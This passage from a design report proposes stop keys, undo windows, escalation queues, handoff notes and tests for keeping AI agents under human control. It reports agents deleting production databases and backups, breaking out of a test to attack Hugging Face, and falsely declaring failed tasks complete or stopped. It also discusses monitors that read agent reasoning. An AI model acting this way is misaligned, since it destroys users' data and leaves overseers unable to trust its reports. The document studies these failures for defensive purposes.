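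| | Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user thought she had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop, override or escalate doesn't restore human control | 42 | 17 |
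| | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo, correct or get redress for the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority | A permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | The user comes to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 54 | 5 |

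When people had too little control over a system, they could often only leave it fully running or shut it off. A German man's Alexa began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. When the design company Figma found that one of its AI tools kept reproducing Apple's weather app, it switched the whole tool off.

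A better stop button would rarely have helped in the incidents where no one intervened in time. A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent's access token was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete live systems. Only a narrower token or a check before the deletion could have saved the data. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left.

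The handoff failures are less concentrated among autonomous agents. In most of the 42 cases, a chatbot kept doing something the user had objected to. For example, Replika's companion bots kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. The high-autonomy cases include those involving Yue's inbox and the Australian technicians.

Repairs failed in different ways for chatbots and autonomous agents. When a chatbot repair failed, it was usually because a false statement came back. Microsoft removed Copilot's false accusations against a German journalist, but they returned three days later. Autonomous agents had often destroyed the data or tools needed to undo their actions. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

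### Regaining control from outside

Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. They cite the police in the German flat, Yue's computer and the intervention at the Australian company. Users should therefore have a second emergency control that still works when the channel they normally use to reach the agent has stopped responding.

The finding is much weaker evidence of how often people need that route. Wang and colleagues give no count for it, and two of their three examples date from 2017 and 2018. An incident database also leaves out most successes, because a stop that works usually goes unreported. The collection can therefore show what people resorted to when the ordinary control failed, but not how often that control works.

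The databases have other gaps. Out of 36 entries with "agent" in the title, the two databases shared only six incidents. When the team checked 280 of the 2,775 records that its searches hadn't picked up, 23 qualified. That rate suggests the searches missed about 230 incidents, so the 695 may be roughly three-quarters of the qualifying incidents in the databases. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode, which suggests that the existing categories are adequate.

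Neither database has a field for the agent's autonomy, for how many actions it took after the last human input, or for whether anyone could undo the result. The researchers judged autonomy from news reports, and two of them nearly always agreed when they separately rated a fifth of the incidents. The reports rarely gave enough consistent detail for finer distinctions than high and low autonomy. The incidents span ten years, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later part, so some differences between the two groups may be due to newer products rather than greater autonomy. All 12 modes appear at both levels, but the researchers built the list from mostly low-autonomy incidents and accept that a different collection might have produced different categories.

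A survey of products doesn't depend on something having gone wrong. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of 30 agents. They name four that act autonomously without a documented pause or stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If Joan's electricity company used such a platform, a clerk who wanted to halt her disconnection might have to halt the agent's work for every other customer too. He would probably hesitate, and would need a manager's permission.

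### Letting a monitor trigger the stop

Software can stop an agent when people would be too slow to do so. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. The need for this monitoring grows with the stakes, with how hard the action is to reverse, and with how freely the agent can choose tools and remember things between sessions. The paper lists payments, deletions and messages as irreversible.

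Some useful monitors are simple. A rule that paused any agent after its twentieth deletion in ten minutes would have capped Yue's losses at about a tenth of what she reported. For Joan, the software could pause the agent before it makes a second payment of the same sum to the same payee within a week, which would have held Friday's $90. These rules count actions, so they don't depend on a model's account of what it is doing.

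A monitor can catch subtler trouble if it also reads the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI introduced an AI monitor of this kind after its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default is right because it requires a pause when staff can't decide in time, but 30 minutes is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Irreversible actions need a similar automatic check that finishes before the action starts.

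Automatic stopping depends on monitoring, which Partnership on AI warns can cost about as much as running the agent. It also warns that a badly tuned monitor will either overwhelm people or miss serious failures. If real failures are rare, most alarms will be false, as with fall detectors. A false alarm that pauses one payment is tolerable, but one that shuts down everything could leave Joan without her tablets. The automatic response should therefore be a narrow pause, with a human deciding whether to go further.

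### Why undo has to come before the action

In the examples of failed repair, as with Joan's letter, the thing needed to undo the action was gone by the time anyone wanted to undo it. Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A builder therefore has to choose a reversible version of the action in advance, and there are several ways to do this.

- Delayed sending holds a message or payment for a set time after the agent has finished with it. Cancelling in that time works completely, because nothing has left yet. An email program's "undo send" button works this way, and once the delay is over the button can't bring the message back.

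- A draft goes further. The agent writes the letter to Joan's neighbour and somebody else sends it, so a bad letter does no harm until a person lets it out.

- A refundable booking depends on the seller's terms. The agent can choose a ticket that Joan may cancel until Thursday, usually at a higher price. The refund gives her the money back, but if she changes her mind again, the seat may have gone to somebody else.

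- A backup lets the owner restore what the agent deletes or overwrites, but only if the agent can't delete the backup too. PocketOS had backups, and one token could destroy them along with the original.

A payment that has reached the plumber's bank is harder to retrieve. The plumber may agree to return it, or the provider can refund Joan from its own funds and try to recover the money from him later. The refund is closer to an undo for Joan, because she gets her $90 back without having to persuade anybody. It also gives the provider a financial reason to prevent the next mistake.

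### When an undo window can replace an approval request

In *Designing For Agentic AI*, a guide for designers, Yocco recommends giving users a log of everything the agent has done, with an undo button beside each action that can be undone. If an action can be undone only for a limited time, the log should show the deadline, such as "Undo available for 15 minutes." This can spare people many approval requests, because they would have to act only on the mistakes while the agent got on with everything else.

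A 15-minute window doesn't help someone at the shops much, though. Suppose again that Joan answers 40% of calls and would catch 70% of the errors she heard about. If the agent holds a payment for 15 minutes and calls her once, she prevents 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of the wrong payments. If it holds the payment for two days and calls three times, it has a 78.4% chance of reaching her, and she prevents 55%.

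An approval request made with the same three calls stops more wrong payments than a delayed payment with an undo window, provided the agent holds the payment when Joan doesn't answer. The only wrong payments that go through are then those she hears about and fails to catch, which is 0.784 × 0.3, or about 24%. The other 76% are stopped, but the agent also holds up 22% of the correct payments. The two methods differ only when no call reaches her. A delayed payment with an undo window is in effect an approval request that treats silence as approval, so it needs Joan's agreement beforehand.

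The window suits small, frequent actions that are nearly always right. For example, the agent could schedule a regular bill payment several days ahead, giving Joan until the due date to cancel it. It could also tidy files, if deleted ones stay recoverable for a month.

An undo window fails when the harm is immediate or falls on someone else. The neighbour can read an insulting letter within a minute. When an agent removes a stranger from a waitlist, its user has the undo button, and the stranger may not know it happened. The window also fails if the mistake is discovered too late, as when Joan learns of an overpayment from her next bill. Fraud is the worst case, because a thief will move the money before the window closes if he can. Yocco himself wants a preview and an explicit choice before a financial transaction of any amount, which would bring back many of the approval requests that undo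 was meant to replace.

He also suggests measuring how often users undo each automated task, and switching off automation for any task they reverse more than 5% of the time. He describes his targets as benchmarks based on industry standards, to be adjusted for the risk, and cites no study for this one. Joan makes two payments a month, so she would need ten months to make 20, and a single reversal would then be exactly 5%. A provider would have to pool data from many users to learn anything from the rate, and a low rate could also mean that users never found the undo button.

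### A stop that works from Joan's phone

Yue could run to her computer to stop her agent. Joan's agent runs in a building she has never seen, so her outside route for stopping it has to be the phone. The specification below is an untested design proposal.

Joan can call the number on her card at any hour, and the first thing she hears is "To stop all payments now, press 1 or say stop." She doesn't need a PIN, for the same reason she doesn't need one to refuse a payment. The keypress goes to the software that enforces her limits, without passing through the agent. That software blocks new payments and letters, including those from sub-agents, suspends the nightly job and sends the bank a request to cancel any scheduled payments. The stop stays in force even if Joan panics and hangs up after pressing 1. Prescriptions continue unless she stops them separately.

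The recording should confirm only what the bank and the software have reported. It might say: "Payments have stopped. We have cancelled Friday's $90. Last Tuesday's $90 has already gone. To ask for it back, press 1." If no confirmation arrives within ten seconds, the recording should tell her that the stop hasn't worked yet and transfer her to a person.

She also needs a way to withdraw the agent's authority when the provider's own system is down. Another single key on her handset can dial her bank, which should be able to revoke the agent's access while leaving her own account open. This is possible only if the agent has credentials separate from hers.

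Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, and should require a PIN and a short conversation, because a fraudster would gain from a restart. The provider should ring her the day after any stop, in case she didn't request it or has forgotten it.

When she presses 1 to ask for her $90 back, the system records her complaint in her own words and opens a case under her phone number, so she doesn't need to write down a reference number. Someone then compares the payment with her limits and the record of what she approved. If the agent broke a limit or paid the wrong person, the provider refunds her first, then tries to recover the money from the plumber itself. If the agent did what her rules allowed, the provider asks the plumber for the money and tells her that he may refuse. Either way, a person calls her with the decision and the reason, and she can ask for someone else to review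 it.

None of this works on the electricity company's agent, which takes no orders from Joan or her provider. Her only override is an appeal, and even a legal right to human review is worth little if her power goes off while she waits. Pressing the key to dispute the disconnection should therefore suspend it until a person has decided. Some customers would use this to put off paying a bill they owe. The company could allow one hold of up to a week per bill, which would cost it at most a week's unpaid electricity, provided someone decides within the week.

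## The person who takes over: staffing, timing and handoff

Someone at the electricity company has to decide Joan's dispute before the hold runs out, and a clerk at her agent's provider takes over the call when the recording can't help. Both will have other cases waiting. Neither can do much for Joan if her case reaches them too late, if they can't tell what the agent has already done, or if they need a supervisor's permission to stop it.

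### Takeovers in Alibaba's customer service

The best evidence on people taking over from an AI agent comes from an experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of China's Alibaba. It ran in August 2024 and covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a different team from the one that collected the 695 incidents, published the results in May 2026 as *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

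For the first two weeks, people handled everything. From 15 August, 302 workers picked at random by Alibaba supervised an AI agent on some of their chats, while the other 345 worked as before. The agent dealt only with standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats, and followed the same written procedures as the workers. One program checked the agent's chats for requests the agent couldn't handle, and another checked for signs of frustration. If either raised an alert, the worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also step in on their own judgement.

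On these standard problems, the agent shortened chats by about 15% but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not clearly change in the main analysis, though it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour version.

To see what the takeovers achieved, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone. People had taken over 65% of the agent's chats.

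| What led to the takeover | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: request beyond the agent | 4,879 (44%) | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Alert: frustrated customer | 954 (9%) | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 (12%) | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35%) | 48% shorter | No clear difference | Down 0.86 |

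(The durations convert the study's logarithmic coefficients into percentages, so they differ from those in its text.)

When a person took over because the agent couldn't handle a request, the chat took longer, but the study measured no other harm. When a person took over after the customer was already frustrated, the results were worse on all three measures. But ratings fell nearly as far when nobody took over (last row), even though those customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute that drop to the agent's manner. A company that counts such chats as successes because they never reached a person is overlooking a drop of most of a point in its customer ratings.

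### Why late takeovers went badly

Wang and colleagues blame the timing of the takeover and its effect on the worker. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's mood had soured, while the other two kinds of takeover came much earlier. After these alerts, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten after the other kinds. They showed as much empathy as usual, but they asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions, and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of about 57%. Wang and colleagues liken this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect nothing they do to help.

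This is believable, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent or not, which supports the overall comparison. The comparison by type depends on the matching, because chats were not randomly assigned to early or late takeovers. The paired chats were similar in the customer's problem, the tone of the first message, the worker's past record and other such characteristics. But every chat in the "frustrated customer" row had gone wrong by definition, while its partner had only started the same way and may have stayed calm. Those chats would look worse than their partners even if each takeover had helped. Workers may also have stepped into the chats they thought they could save.

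Ratings are also sparse, since only about one customer in six leaves one. By my calculation, the difference in ratings between takeovers after a frustration alert and takeovers that workers started themselves could be due to chance, but the nine-point difference in repeat contact is too large to be.

Pay may be part of the explanation. Alibaba paid for these chats by volume, and the study mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats, so a worker lost money by spending twenty minutes winning back an angry customer. A company could change how it pays workers more cheaply than it could build a better frustration detector.

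The agent also dates from 2024. A current one would probably get stuck less often, so the 65% is a poor forecast, but I expect people would react to an angry customer much as they did then. The bigger obstacle to applying the results to Joan is that all these customers were in the chat, where they could show annoyance and answer when a worker asked what had happened.

### Nurses who were not on the line

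ASHABot, the Indian chatbot that refers hard questions to nurses, is closer to a background agent because the nurses may be anywhere when a question arrives. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and a field study in Rajasthan. The chatbot's users are community health workers with three or four weeks of training, who type or speak their questions over WhatsApp. The chatbot searches documents that doctors have checked. If it finds no answer, it says so and passes the question to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers and have 18 months of training.

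The system needs relevant answers from at least three nurses, which a language model then combines into one answer. Where they conflict, the model counts how many nurses support each version and goes with the majority. If there is a tie or there are fewer than three answers, the system asks more nurses. In one example from the model's instructions, four out of five nurses agree that a payment is 600 rupees but split evenly on when it arrives. The health worker would then get no answer, even about the amount.

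Twenty health workers and 15 nurses had access to the chatbot for 107 days in 2024. It couldn't answer 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. To get help with those, it sent the nurses 6,915 prompts, and they agreed to look at a question 1,491 times, or 22%. Only 19 questions ended in a consensus. A nurse took 31 hours on average to reply, and a consensus answer took 59, by which time the health worker had usually found the answer some other way. The times varied enormously and the 59-hour average comes from only 19 cases, but a wait that long would miss the 48-hour deadline on Joan's electricity bill.

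The nurses had reasons to ignore the prompts. They were already overworked and got nothing for answering. None replied after 5 p.m. Some skipped questions they couldn't answer because they feared having their ignorance on record. Others couldn't tell what the health worker meant and had no way to ask her.

Human answers weren't always better, either. The chatbot told a health worker that people should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She doubted this and asked her nurse, who wrongly agreed with her.

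Alibaba's workers were doing their job while a customer waited, whereas ASHABot's nurses were helping someone they couldn't see, as a favour. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the delay comes from the missing live call. Still, "a human will review this" means little until the provider can name the human and the hours they work. Voting suits questions of fact better than emergencies. One person is enough to hold Joan's payment, and a second opinion can come later.

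### How long an escalation waits

Even with paid staff, a case has to wait until someone is free. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building legal and company rules into an agent's software, estimates that wait with the Erlang C formula, which call centres have long used.

Let λ be the number of escalations an hour, μ the number one person can finish in an hour, and c the number of staff. The workload, a = λ / μ, is how many people it would take to keep up if cases arrived at perfectly even intervals. They don't, so some have to wait. The chance that a new case finds everybody busy is

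P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the average wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

Suppose a provider gets 20 escalations an hour, each takes nine minutes, and four clerks are on duty. Then μ is 60/9, or 6.67, and a is 3. B is 81/24 × 4 = 13.5, and the other terms in the denominator add up to 13, so P is 13.5/26.5, or 0.51. The average wait is 0.51 / (26.67 − 20) hours, or about 4.6 minutes.

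| Escalations an hour | Clerks | Time each clerk is busy | Average wait | Cases waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 75% | 4.6 minutes | 10% |
| 24 | 4 | 90% | 17.7 minutes | 40% |
| 24 | 5 | 72% | 2.6 minutes | 4% |

When cases rise by a fifth, the wait becomes almost four times as long. Adding one clerk then brings it below its original level. With four clerks and 27 cases an hour, the queue would never clear. The last column is the one to check against California's 15-minute limit, because even when the average wait is 4.6 minutes, one customer in ten waits more than 15.

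Small teams need more slack for their workload than large ones. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, a paper on staffing an online clinic, cites the classic 1981 square-root rule for large services. Under this rule, a team with 100 times the work needs only about ten times as many spare people. When clerks are busy 90% of the time, cases wait an average of 17.7 minutes with four clerks and less than a minute with forty. Joan's provider may be a small company, in which case it can't copy a bank's staffing ratio.

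The nine minutes can also shrink because clerks under pressure approve whatever the agent proposes, so short waiting times don't show that they reviewed the proposals properly. In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), doctors' speed similarly depends on whether they quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis or make their own.

Besanson compares the average wait with what he calls the reversibility window, the time in which somebody can undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer, the provider has to add staff, block that kind of action or change what it escalates. In his worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software refuses it if nobody responds. Refusing by default suits a purchase order. But the average wait is the wrong figure to compare with the window. With 24 cases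 an hour and four clerks, half the cases would still be waiting after ten minutes (somewhat fewer in practice, because each refusal shortens the queue). Escalating earlier, one of his remedies, also lengthens the wait if it means escalating more cases.

The provider should count all the work an agent creates for people, as *Queue & AI* (2026) argues. Suppose a case takes nine minutes by hand. With the agent's help, a clerk needs three minutes to check it, but one case in five comes back and takes twelve more minutes to correct. The average is 3 + 0.2 × 12, or 5.4 minutes. If three in five come back, the average is 10.2 minutes, and the agent has added to the work. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) similarly finds in its model that adding a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce the number of staff, although it may let them handle each case better.

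### When everything escalates at once

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently. Agents that run on the same software and meet the same event won't oblige.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for a reply in streets already jammed. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure".

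SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Standing still until a human answers is normally the cautious default, but here it harmed people who had nothing to do with the taxis. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo. People affected by an agent need a line that they can still get through on when the agents are stuck.

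*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) is a mathematical model, not a study of a real team. It assumes a fixed team behind an AI whose reliability sometimes drops. The optimal policy escalates fewer cases as the queue grows and more when the AI gets worse. In a crisis the queue grows while the AI gets worse, and past a certain load no policy keeps up. Under this policy, whether a human looked at Joan's payment would depend on how busy the office was. A busy office might fairly skip a case that the agent escalated on its own judgement, but it should not waive a question that Joan's cap requires.

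A provider can prepare for obvious surges in cases. Suppose 2,000 of its users buy electricity from Joan's supplier, and the supplier changes banks. Every user's agent encounters an unfamiliar account number on the same morning, and four clerks who together finish 27 cases an hour would need about 75 hours to clear the resulting cases. Instead, one clerk should ring the supplier on a number the provider already holds, confirm whether the change is genuine, and have the software attach her finding to all 2,000 cases.

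### The handoff note

A handoff note is a record sent with an escalated case so that the human doesn't have to start again. A sample chat in the Alibaba study suggests what happens without a good one. A customer had paid 653 and got back 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The worker who took over asked the customer to confirm the order number, then found that a service fee was missing from the refund and returned the rest. The error was fixed because the customer kept asking about the money and was there to confirm the number.

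ASHABot's nurses weren't in a chat with the person asking the question. They struggled with dosage questions when they weren't told whether the patient was a mother or a newborn.

The handoff note has to cover the original request, what the agent did, what is still pending and what can still be undone. Suppose Joan has missed two calls about her $240 bill, and the provider assigns a clerk to make the third on Tuesday at 11.

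| Part of the note | What it tells the clerk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What was asked | Joan lets the agent pay this supplier up to $160. She hasn't approved $240, and she missed calls on Monday at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. | Her recorded rules; the call log |
| What was done | The agent has paid nothing. The account number matches the one she approved. | The bank; the software that enforces her limits |
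| What is pending | The bill is due on Wednesday at 9 a.m. If nobody reaches Joan, a call to Ruth follows at 1 p.m. and the default applies at 9 p.m. | The supplier's bill; the agent's schedule |
| What can be undone | The supplier would credit an overpayment to the next bill. Paying late costs $15. | The supplier's terms |

The handoff note should start with the deadline and the one decision needed, so that someone with thirty seconds can read them. It should also say how to deal with Joan, who can't read a text message and expects to hear her agreed phrase before she'll discuss money.

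As in Joan's weekly report, the facts in the note should come from records outside the agent wherever possible. The note should also include information that comes only from the agent, labeled as such.

If Joan has left a spoken message, the clerk needs the recording as well as the transcript. ASHABot once transcribed the Hindi word for "weight" as "devotional song", and the nurses worked out the question by listening to the recording. They didn't like playing recordings in public, so the transcript is still useful.

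A good note also shortens the queue. If it cuts each case from nine minutes to seven and a half, the average wait with four clerks receiving 24 cases an hour falls from 17.7 minutes to 3.8, which is nearly as good as hiring a fifth clerk. I assumed the time saved per case, so a provider should measure it. A long, disorganised note could easily make each case slower.

### Authority and workload

The clerk who reads the note has to be able to act on it. In Besanson's design, the person who receives an escalation can approve, refuse or change the action, and the software checks a changed action against the rules again before carrying it out. This second check can catch mistakes such as a clerk typing $1,600 instead of $160.

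A clerk at Joan's provider should be able to do the following without asking anyone:

- hold any action that hasn't taken effect, and cancel orders already at the bank
- pause the agent's payments while leaving her prescriptions running
- refund a mistaken payment up to a set sum, say $250
- call Joan, and then Ruth if Joan has allowed it
- pass the case to a named person who can do more, with a time by which that person must reply

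The clerk shouldn't be able to approve the $240 on Joan's behalf. Working for the provider gives the clerk good reason to stop the provider's agent, but it doesn't entitle the clerk to spend Joan's money. If Joan has left a rule for bills that come up when she can't be reached, the clerk can apply it.

Withholding these powers from clerks moves the queue to their supervisor. Suppose the clerks are not allowed to give refunds, and pass six of their 24 cases an hour to one supervisor, who also takes nine minutes over each. The supervisor is busy 90% of the time, and by the same formula those six customers wait another 81 minutes on average, which a manager will miss by looking only at how fast clerks pick up cases.

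Whoever settles Joan's dispute at the electricity company needs access to the meter readings and permission to find the company at fault.

Authority also makes people nervous. ASHABot's nurses worried that their answers would count against them, for example that colleagues would judge them for not knowing something simple. If a provider punishes every wrong refund, its clerks will pass everything upwards. It should let them write "I don't know", and record their reasons so that it can tell a sensible decision that turned out badly from a careless one. Ramjee and colleagues also recommend limiting how many questions each nurse receives per day.

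It is less clear whether escalations should go to specialists. At Alibaba, workers who supervised the agent also did slightly better on the chats it couldn't take. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09, and the workers left them less often to attend to others. Specialists would lose that benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialists might spot trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with people the agent had already failed, and they could forget how to do ordinary work. For a small provider I'd favour mixed jobs, because escalations wait less when any of four people can take them than when only two can.

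### When the user is absent

When Joan isn't on the line, signs in the transaction have to trigger the escalation, so it can happen before any harm does. The clerk may therefore have a better chance of stepping in on time than Alibaba's workers, who sometimes arrived after the customer had lost patience.

The clerk loses the chance to ask, though, and trying to reach the user takes staff time. Suppose every case needs an answer from a user who picks up 40% of calls, and the clerk tries up to three times. On average, 1.18 calls per case go unanswered. At two minutes each for dialling and updating the note, these calls add 2.4 minutes to the original nine. With 20 cases an hour, four clerks are now busy 95% of the time, and the average wait rises from 4.6 minutes to about 46. A recorded call could replace the clerk's dialling and bring in a clerk once Joan answers, but she may then hear silence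 while it looks for one.

Waiting doesn't harm an absent user until the action takes effect or a deadline passes. Staff should answer live callers mostly in order of arrival, but they should handle absent users' cases in order of when it becomes too late to help. A transfer that leaves at noon comes before a bill due on Wednesday, whichever arrived first. A user deciding which of several agents to answer first makes a similar choice, but here each case belongs to a different person.

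Absent users also don't complain about the wait. A clerk with three people on hold and one case with no caller will take the calls, and nothing will seem wrong until the case expires. The provider should therefore set aside some staff time for these cases, or move each one ahead of the callers as its deadline approaches.

If no staff work at night, the agent should avoid starting anything then that will become irreversible before they return. For example, if the clerks work from eight to six, a payment to a new plumber can wait until nine in the morning, when a clerk can question it.

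Finally, if a clerk misreads Joan's note and cancels the wrong payment, she won't be there to correct the mistake, whereas the Taobao customer kept pressing until the missing money turned up. The clerk's decision should go into Joan's next spoken report alongside the agent's actions, with the same number to ring if she disagrees. If the decision could cut off her electricity or her tablets, somebody should phone her that day.

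## Testing whether override and escalation work

Joan's provider has designed a stop key, a queue for cases and a handoff note, but nobody has tried them. It should first test the mechanism without users, so that it doesn't ask sixty older people to press a key that doesn't work. It should then test with the intended users, then with its own staff, and finally review the logs from live use.

### Stopping the agent at every point in a task

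The tester connects a copy of the system to a simulated bank and replaces the AI model with a script that keeps proposing payments whatever it is told. The tester uses a script because it behaves the same way in every run, and because an enforced stop shouldn't depend on the model.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an interruption set off by a timer tests only whatever happened to be running at that moment. The tester should instead choose points on either side of the moment when an action takes effect outside the system. For Joan's $90 payment to the plumber, these could be:

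| When the tester triggers the stop | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the order | The bank never receives one |
| After sending, before the bank accepts | The bank has no live order |
| After the bank accepts, before the agent hears back | The system cancels the order or reports that it can't; it sends no second order |
| After the agent hears back, before it records the payment | The same, and restarting the agent doesn't pay again |
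| While an approval request is open | The request closes, and a late "yes" does nothing |
| While the agent waits to retry a failed payment | It doesn't retry |
| While a sub-agent is working or a nightly job is queued | Neither acts |

The open request and the retry come from a stop test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around an AI model. Joshi repeats some of the stops thirty times because the software may handle two nearly simultaneous events in either order. One stop test on Joshi's own program failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found out why.

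The tester should count what reaches the pretend bank and ignore what the agent reports. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three attempts. *Nexus* includes a similar experiment in which a twelve-stage job was cancelled after the third stage. The job stopped there if it checked for cancellation before each stage. Without that check, it completed all twelve stages, including eight or nine after the system had acknowledged the cancellation.

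Approvals need testing too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) sets four conditions for them. Nothing the pause is meant to hold back may happen while a person is deciding, a rejected action must never happen, resuming must not repeat an action, and nothing more may take effect after the system reports a stop or a timeout. He tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, and none met all the conditions that applied to it.

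Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held that action while another in the same step went ahead. Suppose Joan's agent proposes, in one step, to hire a new plumber, which needs her approval, and to cancel the old one, which doesn't. If she refuses the new plumber, the agent will already have cancelled the old one. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the five, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 363 that depended on the answer did.

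This isn't always a fault, because a builder might reasonably want harmless work to continue during a pause. It also matters only if the agent proposes such a pair. On ten tasks written to make that possible, GPT-4o proposed one in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Ordinary trial runs may therefore never produce a pair, so the tester should plant one.

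Since this stage needs no people, the provider can repeat it after every software update.

### The intended users, on their own phones

The provider next needs to run tests with people like Joan, on their own handsets at home, with the television on if it usually is. They agree beforehand that some calls over the next six weeks will be tests using the provider's money, but they don't know which ones. Each person gets some correct payment requests, some wrong ones and a payment they need to stop. The provider also makes a fake call to each person without the agreed phrase, to see whether they hang up.

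Nobody prompts them, because prompting can make a design look better than it is, as it did with the drawings in Bangalore. Relatives can distort the result too. In *ExplorAR* (2025), ten of 18 older smartphone users said they preferred to learn apps with help from family or others around them, and only three were willing to explore alone. If Ruth tells Joan which key to press, the tester should record a success with help, separately from unaided successes.

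*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a model for the planted errors. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. A test needs both figures because someone who refused everything would block every error.

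Only four of 34 people refused an unrequested call to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful, while 23 refused an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. The provider should therefore plant unmistakable errors, such as a bill from a plumber Joan never hired. For the two unrequested purchases, people refused 45 of 68 requests, or 66%, which is close to the 70% assumed for Joan. But they read the requests on a screen and answered all 18 in one sitting. If Joan's provider measured a 60% refusal rate by phone, a call would be justified only when the possible loss was at least about $67, rather than $57.

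Asking people whether they felt in control can't replace this test. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including one where they set standing rules and blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. In preliminary work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that users often didn't notice when their oversight lapsed.

### Unannounced drills for staff

Staff should know that drills happen but not when. In some drills, a tester phones and asks for a human. In others, the tester puts an invented case in the queue with nobody on the line, because a busy clerk is most likely to leave those cases waiting.

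Each drill should require a decision that only someone with authority can make, such as holding a payment. Testers should time the drill until someone who can make that decision takes the case. Some drills should come just before closing time, and some handoff notes should contain an amount that doesn't match the bank's record.

Drills also delay real customers. For the four clerks with 24 cases an hour, one extra case an hour would raise the average wait from 17.7 minutes to about 31. A busy provider should spread its drills over months and hold occasional surge drills, with fifty cases at once, when extra staff are available. It should use the results to fix the process rather than to punish clerks, because clerks who expect punishment will concentrate on spotting the drills.

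### Reviewing live use

A reviewer should sample from all the agent's actions, because Joan can't complain about a payment she hasn't noticed. The provider's logs also include the stops that worked, so the reviewer can use them to calculate a failure rate. Wang and colleagues' 42 failed interventions and handoffs came from news reports, which mostly leave out successful stops.

For each sampled action, the reviewer compares the agent's account with outside records. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites so that tasks would go wrong. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete at the end of nearly every altered run, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order. Failure rates should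 be lower in ordinary use, because these tasks were made hard on purpose. But an agent that makes the same mistake with Joan's refund will log it as finished while she is still owed $90.

The reviewer should check the bank's record before reading the agent's explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also make relying too much on the agent seem justified.

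### Measures and their denominators

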